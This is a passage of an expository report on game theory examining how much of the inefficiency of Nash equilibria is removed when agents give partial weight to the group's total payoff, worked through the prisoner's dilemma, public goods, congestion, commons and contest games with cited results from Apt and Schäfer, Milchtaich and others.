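# Whether giving partial weight to the total outcome can remove the inefficiency of competitive equilibria

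## Inefficient equilibria and what it means to weigh the total

Game theory studies situations in which each agent's payoff depends on what the others choose. In many of them, agents who each pursue their own payoff settle into an outcome that is worse for the group than another they could have reached. Economists and computer scientists call such an outcome an inefficient equilibrium. One proposed remedy keeps the rules the same but changes what the agents want, so that each still cares about its own payoff but also gives some weight to the total, which is the sum of the payoffs of everyone counted. This report is about how much of the inefficiency partial weight can remove, when each agent counts others' payoffs for less than its own.

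The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player always gets one point more by defecting: 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two selfish players therefore both defect, and their payoffs add up to 2. If both had cooperated, the total would have been 4.

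Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is the social optimum, a set of choices that maximizes the total. The two differ because of an externality, an effect of one agent's choice on others that the agent's own payoff leaves out. Each defection gives the defector one point and takes two from the other player, so each lowers the total by one, and two defections lower it from 4 to 2.

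### Measuring the loss

Researchers usually express the loss as a ratio. The price of anarchy is the social optimum divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the optimum divided by the total in the best equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 4/2 = 2. For games with several equilibria, *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) describes the price of stability as the loss that remains even if a benevolent coordinator can pick the equilibrium. In games where agents minimize costs, such as travel times, analysts invert the ratio so that a higher number always means a bigger loss. Most published figures are maxima over a class of games. A price of anarchy of 2 for a class means that no equilibrium of any game in it yields less than half the optimum, though the loss in a particular game may be much smaller.

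These ratios depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 points to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes nobody's incentives, and the equilibrium total is still two points below the best total, but the price of anarchy drops from 2 to 24/22, or about 1.09. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, raises this objection to the standard measure and proposes measuring savings from a meaningful baseline instead. Where a game has no natural zero, the absolute loss is probably the safer measure.

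The total also depends on who is included, so this has to be specified for every model. In *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment* (2026), the total includes both the users and the account that makes the payments, so the rewards to participants cancel out as transfers. If the total left out that account, the same rewards would look like a gain to the group.

### The weight r

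Suppose that each agent gives weight r to the total and 1 − r to its own payoff. It then maximizes

(1 − r) × own payoff + r × total.

The total already contains the agent's own payoff. Splitting it into own and others gives (1 − r) × own + r × own + r × others, and the two terms in −r and +r cancel. What remains is

own payoff + r × everyone else's payoffs.

*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) uses both forms and treats r as the degree to which an agent internalizes the interests of the group. At r = 0 the agent is selfish, and at r = 1 it counts everyone equally, itself included. Partial weight means any r strictly between 0 and 1. A negative r would represent spite. All agents have the same r unless the text says otherwise; a mixed population is a group whose members have different values of r.

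The second form contains the central argument for partial weight. An agent considering a different choice compares the change in its own payoff with r times the change in everyone else's. The change in everyone else's payoff is the externality, which selfish agents ignore. In the prisoner's dilemma with r = 1/4, defecting still brings one point, and the two-point harm to the other player counts as half a point, so the player defects anyway. The harm outweighs the gain only once r exceeds one half. An agent can therefore count only part of a harm and still refrain from causing it, as long as that part exceeds the agent's gain.

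At r = 1 every social optimum is an equilibrium, because no single change can raise a total that is already at its maximum. It remains open how far below 1 the weight can go. The argument also covers only one agent's decision, with everyone else's choices held fixed. It does not establish how others respond to a more considerate agent, or which equilibrium a group reaches when there are several.

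The same arithmetic appears in taxation. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed charging each road user for the harm they cause others, and a toll set that way leads selfish drivers to the social optimum. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, point out that in their model of partial altruism, an agent with weight r acts like one that pays a charge of r times the harm its choice does to others.

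The total is the sum of the agents' original payoffs, before any concern for others is added. An agent therefore counts what another agent receives, but not that agent's satisfaction at what third parties receive. (Chen and colleagues mention recursive versions, which reduce to the simple one under suitable technical conditions.) The original payoffs also measure how well the group does. If all n agents hold the same r, their weighted payoffs sum to (1 − r + rn) times the total, so the ratio between an equilibrium and the optimum is the same whether it is computed from original or weighted payoffs.

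Nobody claims that the linear form describes human motives accurately. It leaves out reciprocity, where people are kind only to those who are kind to them, and aversion to unequal shares. Chen and colleagues want qualitative insight from it, which seems the right aim. Milchtaich adds a reason to think the insight may hold beyond the linear form. The surprising effects in Milchtaich's paper already appear at values of r arbitrarily close to 0, where many richer models of concern are roughly linear.

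### From Edgeworth to Ledyard

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth gave the formula in a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), before game theory existed. Two people, X and Y, are bargaining, and their utilities are P and Π respectively. Edgeworth supposed that if they have some sympathy for each other, X will aim to maximize P + λΠ, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy", and Y will aim to maximize Π + μP. This is own payoff + r × others for a group of two, except that the two weights can differ.

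Edgeworth applied the coefficients of sympathy to a different problem from the prisoner's dilemma. Two bargainers can end up at any point on what he called the contract curve, the set of settlements that cannot be changed to the benefit of both. Every point on the curve is therefore efficient, unlike mutual defection, but the bargainers disagree about which to choose. As the coefficients grow, the curve narrows until only the settlement with the greatest total utility remains.

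An appendix to *Mathematical Psychics* describes the state of mind behind the coefficient. Edgeworth placed it in a temperate region between "the frozen pole of egoism and the tropical expanse of utilitarianism", where a neighbor's happiness "counts for a fraction". He thought this fraction shrinks with social distance, so one person would give different people different weights. Using a single r for all others leaves out this variation.

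Biologists arrived at the same expression in the 1960s. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors acts that maximize the actor's own fitness plus r times the fitness of each relative affected, where r measures how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings). John Ledyard suggested a linear model of altruism in the 1990s, in a survey of experiments on public goods. Chen and colleagues build on his model and call it the first published suggestion they know of for a model like theirs, though Edgeworth's footnote came more than a century earlier.

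### One preference, four formulas

Computer scientists who took up the idea from 2008 onward formalized it in several ways, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the total to each agent's own payoff. Chen and Kempe (2008) divide the total by the number of agents, n, and then give it a weight β. Chen and colleagues use the weight r under another name, γ in the table below. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, put a weight δ on the other agents' payoffs and 1 − δ on the agent's own.

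Apt and Schäfer proved that the four formulas are interchangeable. Once the parameters match, each formula is a positive multiple of the others, and multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive constant does not change its choices. The table converts each parameter to r.

| The agent maximizes | Range of the parameter | Weight r | r when the parameter is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| own + α × total | 0 upward | α/(1 + α) | 1/3 |
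| (1 − β) × own + β × total/n | 0 to 1 | β/(n − (n − 1)β) | 1/(n + 1) |
| (1 − γ) × own + γ × total | 0 to 1 | γ | 1/2 |
| (1 − δ) × own + δ × others | 0 to 1/2 | δ/(1 − δ) | 1 |

The word "half" can be misleading, as the last column shows. In the model of Caragiannis and colleagues, δ = 1/2 means full weight, r = 1, because it gives the same coefficient to oneself and to everyone else. Their δ can exceed 1/2, but an agent then cares more about each of the others than about itself, which does not correspond to any r up to 1.

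Dividing the total by the number of agents lowers r, each agent's concern for every other agent. With β = 1/2, r is 1/3 for two agents, 1/11 for ten, and 1/101 for a hundred. Someone who holds β fixed while enlarging the group therefore also lowers r, and could easily mistake the result for an effect of group size. Keeping r at 1/2 among a hundred agents requires a β of about 0.99. The α scale can also mislead, since α = 1 sounds like full weight but gives r = 1/2, and no finite α gives r = 1.

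### Two meanings of closing the gap

Saying that a weight closes the gap between equilibrium and optimum can mean either that it makes the social optimum an equilibrium, so that agents who get there have no reason to leave, or that it reduces the loss at the equilibria agents actually reach. The difference is hard to see in the prisoner's dilemma, because once r exceeds one half, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium and the claim holds in both senses.

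In other games, the best equilibrium can be efficient while the worst is not. In the blockchain game, a suitable reward scheme makes full contribution an equilibrium. Where full contribution is also the social optimum, the price of stability is 1. But if success requires at least two contributors, everyone abstaining is also an equilibrium. That equilibrium yields nothing, so *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment* puts the price of anarchy at infinity.

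We also can't infer from the size of the loss how much weight on the total would make the optimum an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer showed this with a family of prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, a lone defector gets 1 + x and leaves the other with 0, and mutual defection gives each player 1/L. Selfish players end up with 1/L of the optimal total. A lone defector gains x and reduces the other player's payoff by 1, so cooperation becomes an equilibrium once r reaches x, whatever L is. With x = 0.1 and L = 100, selfish players lose 99 percent of the optimum, yet a weight of 0.1 makes cooperation an equilibrium. With x = 0.9 and L = 1.01, they lose about one percent, and the weight has to reach 0.9.

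A weight can also reduce the loss without making the optimum an equilibrium. In Cournot competition, where firms decide how much to produce and a larger combined output lowers the price, Apt and Schäfer find that no partial weight makes the firms' joint optimum an equilibrium. Milchtaich gives an example of a Cournot market with two firms and two equilibria. As r rises, both firms' profits rise at the stable equilibrium, where incentives counteract small departures, but fall at the unstable one.

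Inefficiency can rise in one sense while falling in the other. For a broad class of congestion games, in which agents share facilities that slow down with use, Chen and colleagues report that as the weight increases, the price of anarchy rises but their upper bound on the price of stability falls. They explain that an agent who considers more people sees more reasons not to switch, so more outcomes are equilibria, both good and bad. The answers in later sections therefore differ for the two senses. The weight that makes the optimum an equilibrium comes first because it has an exact formula.

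## How much weight makes the best outcome an equilibrium

A group at a social optimum stays there only if no single agent gains by leaving. The weight that agents must give to the total outcome therefore depends on how much one of them could gain by leaving. Apt and Schäfer use this idea to define the selfishness level of a game.

### Calculating the selfishness level

Suppose that agents maximize own payoff + α × total, and that one of them considers a move away from the optimum that would raise its own payoff and lower the total. The agent stays put if α times the loss in the total is at least as large as its own gain, that is, if α is at least

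own gain ÷ loss in the total.

Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of the move. Defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gains the defector one point and lowers the total by one, so its appeal factor is 1.

The α that a social optimum requires is the largest appeal factor among the moves by which a single agent would raise its own payoff, because a weight that deters the most appealing move also deters the others. If the game has several optima, the selfishness level is the smallest α that any of them requires. Any larger α also makes a social optimum an equilibrium.

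The ratio is simpler in terms of r. The loss in the total equals the harm to others minus the deviator's gain, and substituting this into r = α/(1 + α) gives

r = own gain ÷ harm to everyone else.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives the familiar threshold of 1/2. Unlike the price of anarchy, the threshold stays the same when a constant is added to every payoff, because the formula uses only differences between payoffs.

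### When some partial weight is enough

The appeal factor has no finite value when an agent can gain by moving alone from one social optimum to another, because the total stays the same. Concern for the total then gives the agent no reason to stay, however large α is.

Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is finite exactly when the game has an optimum that meets two conditions: no agent gains by moving alone from it to another optimum, and the appeal factors of all other profitable moves from it stay below some fixed number. They call an optimum that meets the first condition "stable", which is different from the stability of an equilibrium. If each agent has finitely many choices, appeal factors cannot grow without limit, so only the first condition matters. A finite game with a single optimum always meets it, so some weight below 1 makes that optimum an equilibrium. With a continuous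 range of choices, appeal factors can grow without limit as moves get smaller, which is why no partial weight is enough in Cournot competition.

Matching pennies is a finite game in which no weight on the total makes an optimum an equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ. The total is always zero, so every outcome is an optimum, but in every outcome the loser wants to switch. The selfishness level is therefore infinite, because its definition covers only equilibria in which players don't randomize. If they may randomize, tossing fair coins is an equilibrium even for selfish players, and the level is 0.

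No single weight below 1 works for every finite game, because Apt and Schäfer show how to construct games with any selfishness level.

### Thresholds in social dilemmas

The table applies the formula to four games.

| Game | Deviator's gain | Harm to others | Threshold for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with n players | c | b(n − 1) | c/(b(n − 1)) |
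| Public goods game | 1 − m/n | m(n − 1)/n | (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) |
| Traveler's dilemma | b − 1 | b + 1 | (b − 1)/(b + 1) |

In the n-player prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up a payoff of c so that each of the other n − 1 players gains b. A defector keeps c, and each of the others goes without b.

In the public goods game, n players each decide how much of a budget to put into a common pot. The organizer multiplies the pot by m, which is greater than 1 but less than n, and divides it equally among all players. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each unit contributed returns 0.40 to every player. A player who withholds a unit gains 0.60 and costs the other three a total of 1.20, so the threshold weight is 1/2.

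In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus of b for the player who made it and minus a penalty of b for the other. For any bonus above 1, selfish players undercut each other until both claim 2, for a total of 4 instead of 200. If both claim 100, a player's best deviation is to claim 99, which gains that player b − 1 and costs the other b + 1. The weight on the total needed to make 100 each an equilibrium is 1/3 for a bonus of 2 and about 0.82 for a bonus of 10.

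Group size has opposite effects in the n-player prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game:

| Players | Prisoner's dilemma (b = 2, c = 1) | Public goods game (m = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.62 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each new player receives b from every cooperator, so the harm from defecting grows with the group while the saving stays at c. In the public goods game, the pot pays out m per unit contributed no matter how many people share it, so each new player reduces the contributor's own share and makes withholding more profitable. The harm to others also grows, but proportionally less. Between four and a hundred players, the gain from withholding a unit rises by 64 percent and the harm by 32 percent. In very large groups, the threshold weight approaches 1/m.

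*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies a game that falls between these cases. Defecting gains a player 1, and cooperating produces a benefit of 3 that the other players divide. The players agree to keep a share s of their rewards and split the rest equally among the others. In terms of r, the threshold for cooperation is 1/3 for a group of any size, since the gain from defecting is always 1 and the harm to others is always 3. The largest s that still makes cooperation worthwhile does fall with group size, from 3/4 for two players to 3/5 for three and about 3 percent for a hundred, because the same concern for each person takes up more of a player's rewards when there are more people. Whether a larger group needs more concern thus depends on whether extra members add to the benefit or only divide it.

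### Below the threshold

A weight just below the threshold may not improve the outcome at all. In the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, at r = 0.49 each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so nobody contributes, just as at r = 0. At r = 0.51, everyone contributes their whole budget. If each budget is 1, the total payoff rises from 4 to 6.4.

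The jump is abrupt because every unit contributed has the same effect. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with diminishing returns, in which the first part of each contribution has a higher multiplier than the rest. Each part then has its own threshold. Suppose four players have budgets of 1, with a multiplier of 2 on the first half and 1.6 on the second. The threshold is 1/3 for the first half and 1/2 for the second. At r = 0.4, everyone contributes half, and the total is 6, compared with 4 for selfish players and 7.2 at the optimum.

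A weight of 0.4 recovers more than 60 percent of the loss, although the optimum is not an equilibrium until the weight reaches 1/2. The selfishness level depends only on the most tempting deviation, so it can overstate how much concern a group needs to recover most of the loss. Many real public goods have diminishing returns, so gradual improvement is probably more common in practice than a sudden jump.

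### Congestion and shared costs

Every congestion game with finitely many agents and choices has a finite selfishness level. Such games have a potential function, which assigns each outcome a number that rises whenever an agent makes a move that benefits itself. At the social optimum with the highest potential, no agent can gain by moving alone to another optimum, because that optimum would then have a higher potential.

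The required weight can still be close to 1. In an example from Apt and Schäfer, here with specific numbers, two drivers choose between two roads. One road always takes 2.9 minutes; the other takes one minute for a single driver and two minutes each if both use it. The best arrangement puts one driver on each road, for a total of 3.9 minutes. The driver on the slow road could save 0.9 minutes by switching, but this would delay the other driver by one minute, so the required weight is 0.9. If the slow road took 2.99 minutes, it would be 0.99. Yet in either case, selfish drivers would both take the fast road, for a total of only 4 minutes.

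This example also explains an apparent conflict with published bounds on the price of stability. For congestion games in which delays rise linearly with use, Chen and colleagues' upper bound is 2/(1 + r), which reaches 1 only at full weight. In each finite game, the price of stability reaches 1 before full weight, but the class contains games whose thresholds are arbitrarily close to full weight.

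In cost-sharing games, the users of a facility split its cost equally. If each agent uses one facility, Apt and Schäfer show that a weight of

1 − 2 × (cheapest facility's cost ÷ dearest facility's cost)

is always enough, and that some games need all of it. When the dearest facility costs at most twice as much as the cheapest, no weight is necessary. Suppose that one agent must use a facility that costs 10, and another can either share it or pay 2 for a facility of its own. Leaving saves the second agent 3 and costs the first agent 5, so the threshold is 3/5. The number of agents does not enter the formula, whereas the worst-case price of anarchy for these games equals the number of agents.

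The ratio of costs gives no such guarantee when agents need several facilities at once. An agent may then save a lot by a move that raises the total cost only slightly, which pushes the threshold toward 1. Whole-number costs prevent such small increases, because any rise in the total is then at least 1. A weight of 1 − 2/(L × highest cost) is then enough, where L is the largest number of facilities that any agent can use. Apt and Schäfer derive a similar bound for linear congestion games with whole-number coefficients, which also does not depend on the number of agents.

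### One good equilibrium among several

At the threshold, some social optimum becomes an equilibrium, but bad equilibria may remain. In the traveler's dilemma, an extreme case, both players claiming 2 is an equilibrium at every weight below 1, because a player who claims more only transfers b to the other. Below the threshold this is the only equilibrium. At the threshold, all 99 matching pairs of claims are equilibria, so the total can be anything from 4 to 200, depending on what the players expect of each other.

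Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter definition that requires every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that the required weight is then often infinite. For example, if two players receive 1 each when both choose A and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium at any weight, because switching alone raises neither player's payoff.

Willis and colleagues instead ask when cooperation becomes dominant, that is, a player's best choice whatever the others do. In their version of the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Selfish players have no reason to leave mutual cooperation, so the selfishness level is 0. But a player who expects the other to defect gains 1 by defecting too, while the other loses 2, so cooperation becomes dominant only when r exceeds 1/2.

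Equal weights sometimes cannot make the best outcome dominant. In a three-player game that Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison, the total is highest when exactly two players cooperate, which gives the defector 4 and each cooperator 1.5. At r = 1/3, all three outcomes with two cooperators are equilibria, but the players are in identical positions and cannot tell who should defect. If they agree in advance to share rewards unequally, they can make one of the three outcomes dominant.

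### When agents are unsure of each other's weights

In the prisoner's dilemma, the incentive to exploit a cooperator and the fear of being exploited give rise to separate cutoffs. Let mutual cooperation pay R each and mutual defection P each, and let a lone defector receive T and a lone cooperator S. Dividing gain by harm in each case gives the two cutoffs in Hashidate (2026), *Social Preferences and Cooperation*:

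- Against a cooperator, cooperating is best if r is at least (T − R)/(R − S), the temptation cutoff.
- Against a defector, cooperating is best if r is at least (P − S)/(T − P), the fear cutoff.

The temptation cutoff corresponds to the selfishness level. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the temptation and fear cutoffs both equal 1/2, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium once r exceeds 1/2. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the cutoffs can differ. If the fear cutoff is higher, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria at weights between the two. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, reach the same conclusion for games that correspond to S = 0: when P exceeds T − R, the selfishness level turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the temptation cutoff is higher, each player prefers to do the opposite of the other at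 weights between the two.

Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which T was 7, P was 2 and S was 1. As R rose from 3 to 6, cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent. The temptation cutoff falls from 2 to 0.2 as R rises, while the fear cutoff stays at 0.2. We would expect this pattern if people's weights vary, because more people would clear a lower cutoff, though other motives could also produce it.

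Hashidate then supposes that players know their own weights but not each other's. All that matters about the other player is q, the probability that they will cooperate. A player cooperates if its r is at least

[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] ÷ [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)],

which is the expected gain from defecting divided by the expected harm. The cutoff moves from the fear value at q = 0 to the temptation value at q = 1.

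If T − R is larger than P − S, a player who expects the other to cooperate needs a higher weight r to cooperate, and there is only one equilibrium in which both players use the same rule. With T = 10, R = 5, P = 1, S = 0 and weights spread evenly between 1/9 and 1, the 57 percent of players with r above about 0.49 cooperate.

If P − S is larger, expecting cooperation lowers the cutoff, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −2 and weights spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria. Payoffs, weights and beliefs about the distribution of weights are the same in both. But universal defection is fragile in this example. If players expect 1 percent of others to cooperate, about 1.5 percent will, and if expectations then follow behavior, cooperation rises until it is universal. Universal defection would be robust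 if everyone's weight were close to 2/3, because players would then cooperate only if they expected at least 40 percent of others to cooperate.

Hashidate also argues that players need confidence in their beliefs. A player who distrusts its estimate of others' weights guards against error by assuming lower ones, and in the example with T = 10, cooperation breaks down once confidence falls below a critical level. This is doubtful for that example, because the argument uses a simplification that, as Hashidate acknowledges, ignores the other player's equilibrium response, and the cutoff formula implies the opposite. Defecting against a cooperator raises the player's own payoff by 5 and lowers the other player's by 5, but defecting against a defector raises it by only 1 and lowers the other's by 9. A pessimistic player therefore needs less concern for the other player to cooperate. The argument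 is more convincing when P − S exceeds T − R, since pessimism then raises the cutoff.

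## Shared resources and contests, where the loss shrinks but remains

In most of the games so far, some weight below 1 makes the social optimum an equilibrium. No such weight exists in two common situations: when people share a resource that loses value as they use more of it, and when they spend effort competing for a prize. Partial weight still reduces the loss in both, but much faster for shared resources than for contests.

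### A shared resource

Apt and Schäfer analyze a standard model of the tragedy of the commons, the overuse of a resource that is open to everyone. Each of n players takes some amount between 0 and 1 of a shared resource, such as a pasture. If the players take S in all, every unit is worth 1 − S to whoever took it. A player who takes s therefore receives

s × (1 − S),

or nothing if S is above 1. The total counts the n players and nobody else. It equals S(1 − S), which peaks at 1/4 when the players together take half of the resource.

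Suppose that two players are at this optimum, with 1/4 each, and one of them considers taking a little more.

| Extra take | Own gain | Harm to the other | Fall in the total | Weight that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.000249 | 0.00025 | 0.000001 | 0.996 |

An extra take of e raises the player's own payoff by e/4 − e² and lowers the other player's by e/4, so the total falls by only e². If e is ten times smaller, the player's gain is roughly ten times smaller, but the fall in the total is a hundred times smaller. The appeal factor, which is the gain divided by the fall in the total, therefore grows without limit as e shrinks, and the selfishness level is infinite. The weight needed to deter an extra take of e is 1 − 4e, which approaches 1 as e shrinks, so no single weight below 1 deters every extra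 take.

Dividing the resource differently does not help. A player who takes an amount a at the optimum gains e(1/2 − a) − e² by taking e more, which is positive for small e whenever a is below 1/2. Since the players take 1/2 in total, at most one of them can take 1/2, and all the others would gain by taking slightly more.

The total outcome barely changes near its peak, so a small increase in use from that point benefits the user almost exactly as much as it harms everyone else. A player who counts only part of that harm will therefore increase their use. But a small amount of overuse reduces the total very little, so the loss that remains under partial weight may be small.

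### How much of the loss remains

A player with weight r who takes one more unit gains its value, 1 − S. The extra use also makes every other unit worth less, which costs the player s on its own take and costs the others S − s on theirs. The player counts r times the harm to the others, and stops when

1 − S − s − r(S − s) = 0.

For any r below 1, this condition gives every player the same take, 1/(n + 1 + r(n − 1)). The attainable total is 1/4, so the share of it that the players lose is 1 − 4S(1 − S), or (2S − 1)². Substituting the equilibrium value of S gives

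share lost = [(n − 1)(1 − r) ÷ (n + 1 + r(n − 1))]².

| Players | r = 0 | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 15.3% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 34.9% | 10.8% | 2.0% |

No weight below 1 eliminates the loss, but a weight of 1/2 removes 82 percent of it for two players and 87 percent for ten. The first increases in weight reduce the loss most. Among ten players, raising the weight r from 0 to 1/4 recovers about 41 percent of the attainable total, and raising it from 1/4 to 1/2 recovers another 18 percent. Ten players take 91 percent of the resource when they are selfish (r = 0) and 65 percent at r = 1/2, compared with the ideal 50 percent.

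Apt and Schäfer take an infinite selfishness level to mean that players will not select a social optimum however much weight they give to the group's welfare. That is correct for the exact optimum, but an infinite level is a poor measure of how well the group does. The same caution applies to competition between producers who choose quantities, which has the same mathematical form.

The table also suggests that partial weight limits the loss even in very large groups, provided r stays fixed as the group grows. In that case the loss approaches [(1 − r)/(1 + r)]² as n grows, which is 100 percent for selfish players but only 11.1 percent at r = 1/2, the same as for two selfish players. If each player instead puts half its weight on the group's average payoff, r falls to 1/(n + 1), and the loss is 48 percent of the attainable total with ten players and 92 percent with a hundred. Whether moderate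 concern protects a large commons therefore depends on whether people care about each user or only about the average.

All these figures describe the only equilibrium in which the resource yields anything. The game also has equilibria in which it yields nothing. If two players each try to take the whole resource, it is worthless to both, and neither can restore its value by taking less, because the other is still trying to take all of it. No player can change anyone's payoff by acting alone, so this is an equilibrium at every weight, including r = 1.

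### Contests for a prize

In a contest, the players waste effort instead of overusing a resource. Suppose two firms lobby for a license worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the combined effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analyzed it in 1980. One firm always gets the license, so their total payoff is V minus what they both spend. That total is highest when neither firm spends anything and chance decides the winner. It counts only the contestants' payoffs and treats effort as pure waste, which suits lobbying better than a race to find a vaccine.

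If the firms spend x and y, a little more effort by the first raises its chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)². The second firm's chance falls at the same rate. A firm with weight r subtracts r times the other's loss from its own gain, so it values the extra chance at only (1 − r)V, and it stops spending when

(1 − r)V × y/(x + y)² = 1.

The condition for the second firm is the same with x and y exchanged. Both firms therefore spend (1 − r)V/4, for a combined (1 − r)V/2. Selfish firms waste half of the prize, firms with r = 1/2 waste a quarter, and firms with r = 3/4 waste an eighth.

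The waste grows with the number of contestants. For n identical selfish contestants whose costs rise as effort to the power γ, *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the wasted share of the prize as (1/γ) × (n − 1)/n. If each contestant instead gives weight r to the total outcome, the same derivation gives this share multiplied by 1 − r. With γ = 1, ten selfish contestants waste 90 percent of the prize, and a weight of 1/2 reduces this to 45 percent. Raising γ from 1 to 2, so that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, would also halve the waste.

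A weight of 1/2 thus removes half the loss in the contest and more than four-fifths of the loss in the commons. In the contest, every dollar of effort lowers the total by a dollar, even near the optimum, so the loss shrinks only in proportion to effort.

### Unequal contestants and uncertain power

In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) point out that contestants behave the same whether they care about each other's costs or only about each other's chances of winning, because neither can control what the other spends. Partial weight works only by making the prize less worth fighting for, so a contestant with weight r acts as if a prize of value V were worth (1 − r)V.

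Milchtaich and Zahojay prove that partial weight also helps when the two contestants have different costs. For a broad class of cost functions, including all those whose marginal cost never falls, both contestants spend less as r rises, and their total payoff increases. Suppose effort costs one contestant three times as much per unit as the other. If both are selfish, together they waste 3/8 of the prize, and the one with the lower cost wins three times out of four. At r = 1/2 they waste half as much and their chances of winning are unchanged, so both are better off.

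In a second version of the model, two politicians are equally likely to make the decision, and each contestant receives a possibly mistaken signal about which one will. Contestants can spend money on both, but only money spent on the one who decides affects the outcome. In the symmetric equilibrium, each contestant spends more on the politician it thinks more likely to decide and a smaller amount on the other as a hedge. Milchtaich and Zahojay show that both amounts fall linearly as r rises and reach zero at r = 1.

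Under their formulas, if the two signals are independent and each is right 80 percent of the time, a selfish contestant spends about 17.9 percent of the prize on the politician its signal points to and 2.9 percent on the other. Together the two contestants waste about 42 percent of the prize, compared with 50 percent if they knew who was in power. At r = 1/2, all of these amounts are halved, so uncertainty about who decides does not weaken the effect of partial weight.

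Mutual concern helps in contests, but in some other games it makes everyone worse off, as at the unstable equilibrium of the Cournot market with two firms. Milchtaich and Zahojay say the difference arises because, in a contest, an extra unit of effort by one contestant lowers the total by the same amount whatever the other does. In a two-player game with this feature, any equilibrium where every deviation would hurt the player who makes it is also stable, meaning that players who moved away from it one after the other would on average lose by moving. When the equilibria at two different weights are both stable in this way, the one with the higher weight has the higher total.

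This argument holds for any formula for the chance of winning, as long as each additional unit of effort raises a contestant's chance by less than the one before and costs at least as much. So the conclusion that concern reduces waste is more general than the finding that a weight of 1/2 reduces it by exactly half.

### When the best choice is at the limit of the range

In the commons and the contest, players can choose any amount in a continuous range, but this alone does not make full weight necessary. Players in the public goods game can also contribute any part of their budgets, and partial weight is enough there. The optimum in that game is for everyone to contribute the maximum, their whole budget, and every unit withheld lowers the total by the same amount.

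*Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) gives an example in which the loss shrinks gradually and then disappears. Three players each ship one unit of freight, which they can divide in any proportion between a short route with three links and a long route with four. Three of the links belong only to long routes. The other links on a player's long route belong to the other players' short routes. The cost of a link per unit of freight equals the load on it, plus 2 if the link belongs only to long routes.

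The total cost is lowest, at 9, when everyone uses only the short routes, so that each of their nine links carries one unit. Selfish players deviate from this because each player's freight slows its own route. Near the optimum, diverting a little freight to the long route saves a player 6 per unit on the short route and adds 5 per unit on the long one, for a net gain of 1. It also adds 3 per unit to the other two players' costs, because the diverted freight uses their links. Dividing the gain by the harm gives a threshold weight of 1/3.

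Below this threshold, each player sends a share (1 − 3r)/(10 − 4r) of its freight the long way.

| Weight r | Share on the long route | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 9.69 |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 9.49 |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 9.28 |
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 9.07 |
| 1/3 or more | 0% | 9.00 |

If each player diverts a share q, the total cost is 9 + 6q + 9q². Unlike in the commons, even a very small diversion raises the total cost in proportion to its size, because of the term 6q. The optimum is at q = 0, the edge of the range, because players cannot send a negative share by the long route. If they could, a slightly negative share would lower the total cost further.

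Milchtaich proves that in this class of games, where players can split their loads and the cost of each link rises linearly with use, all equilibria at a given weight r have the same total cost, which never rises as r increases. If costs are never negative, the total is at most (1/(1 + r) + 1/2) times the optimum, or 1.5 times for selfish players (r = 0) and about 1.17 times at r = 1/2.

### Which losses a partial weight can remove

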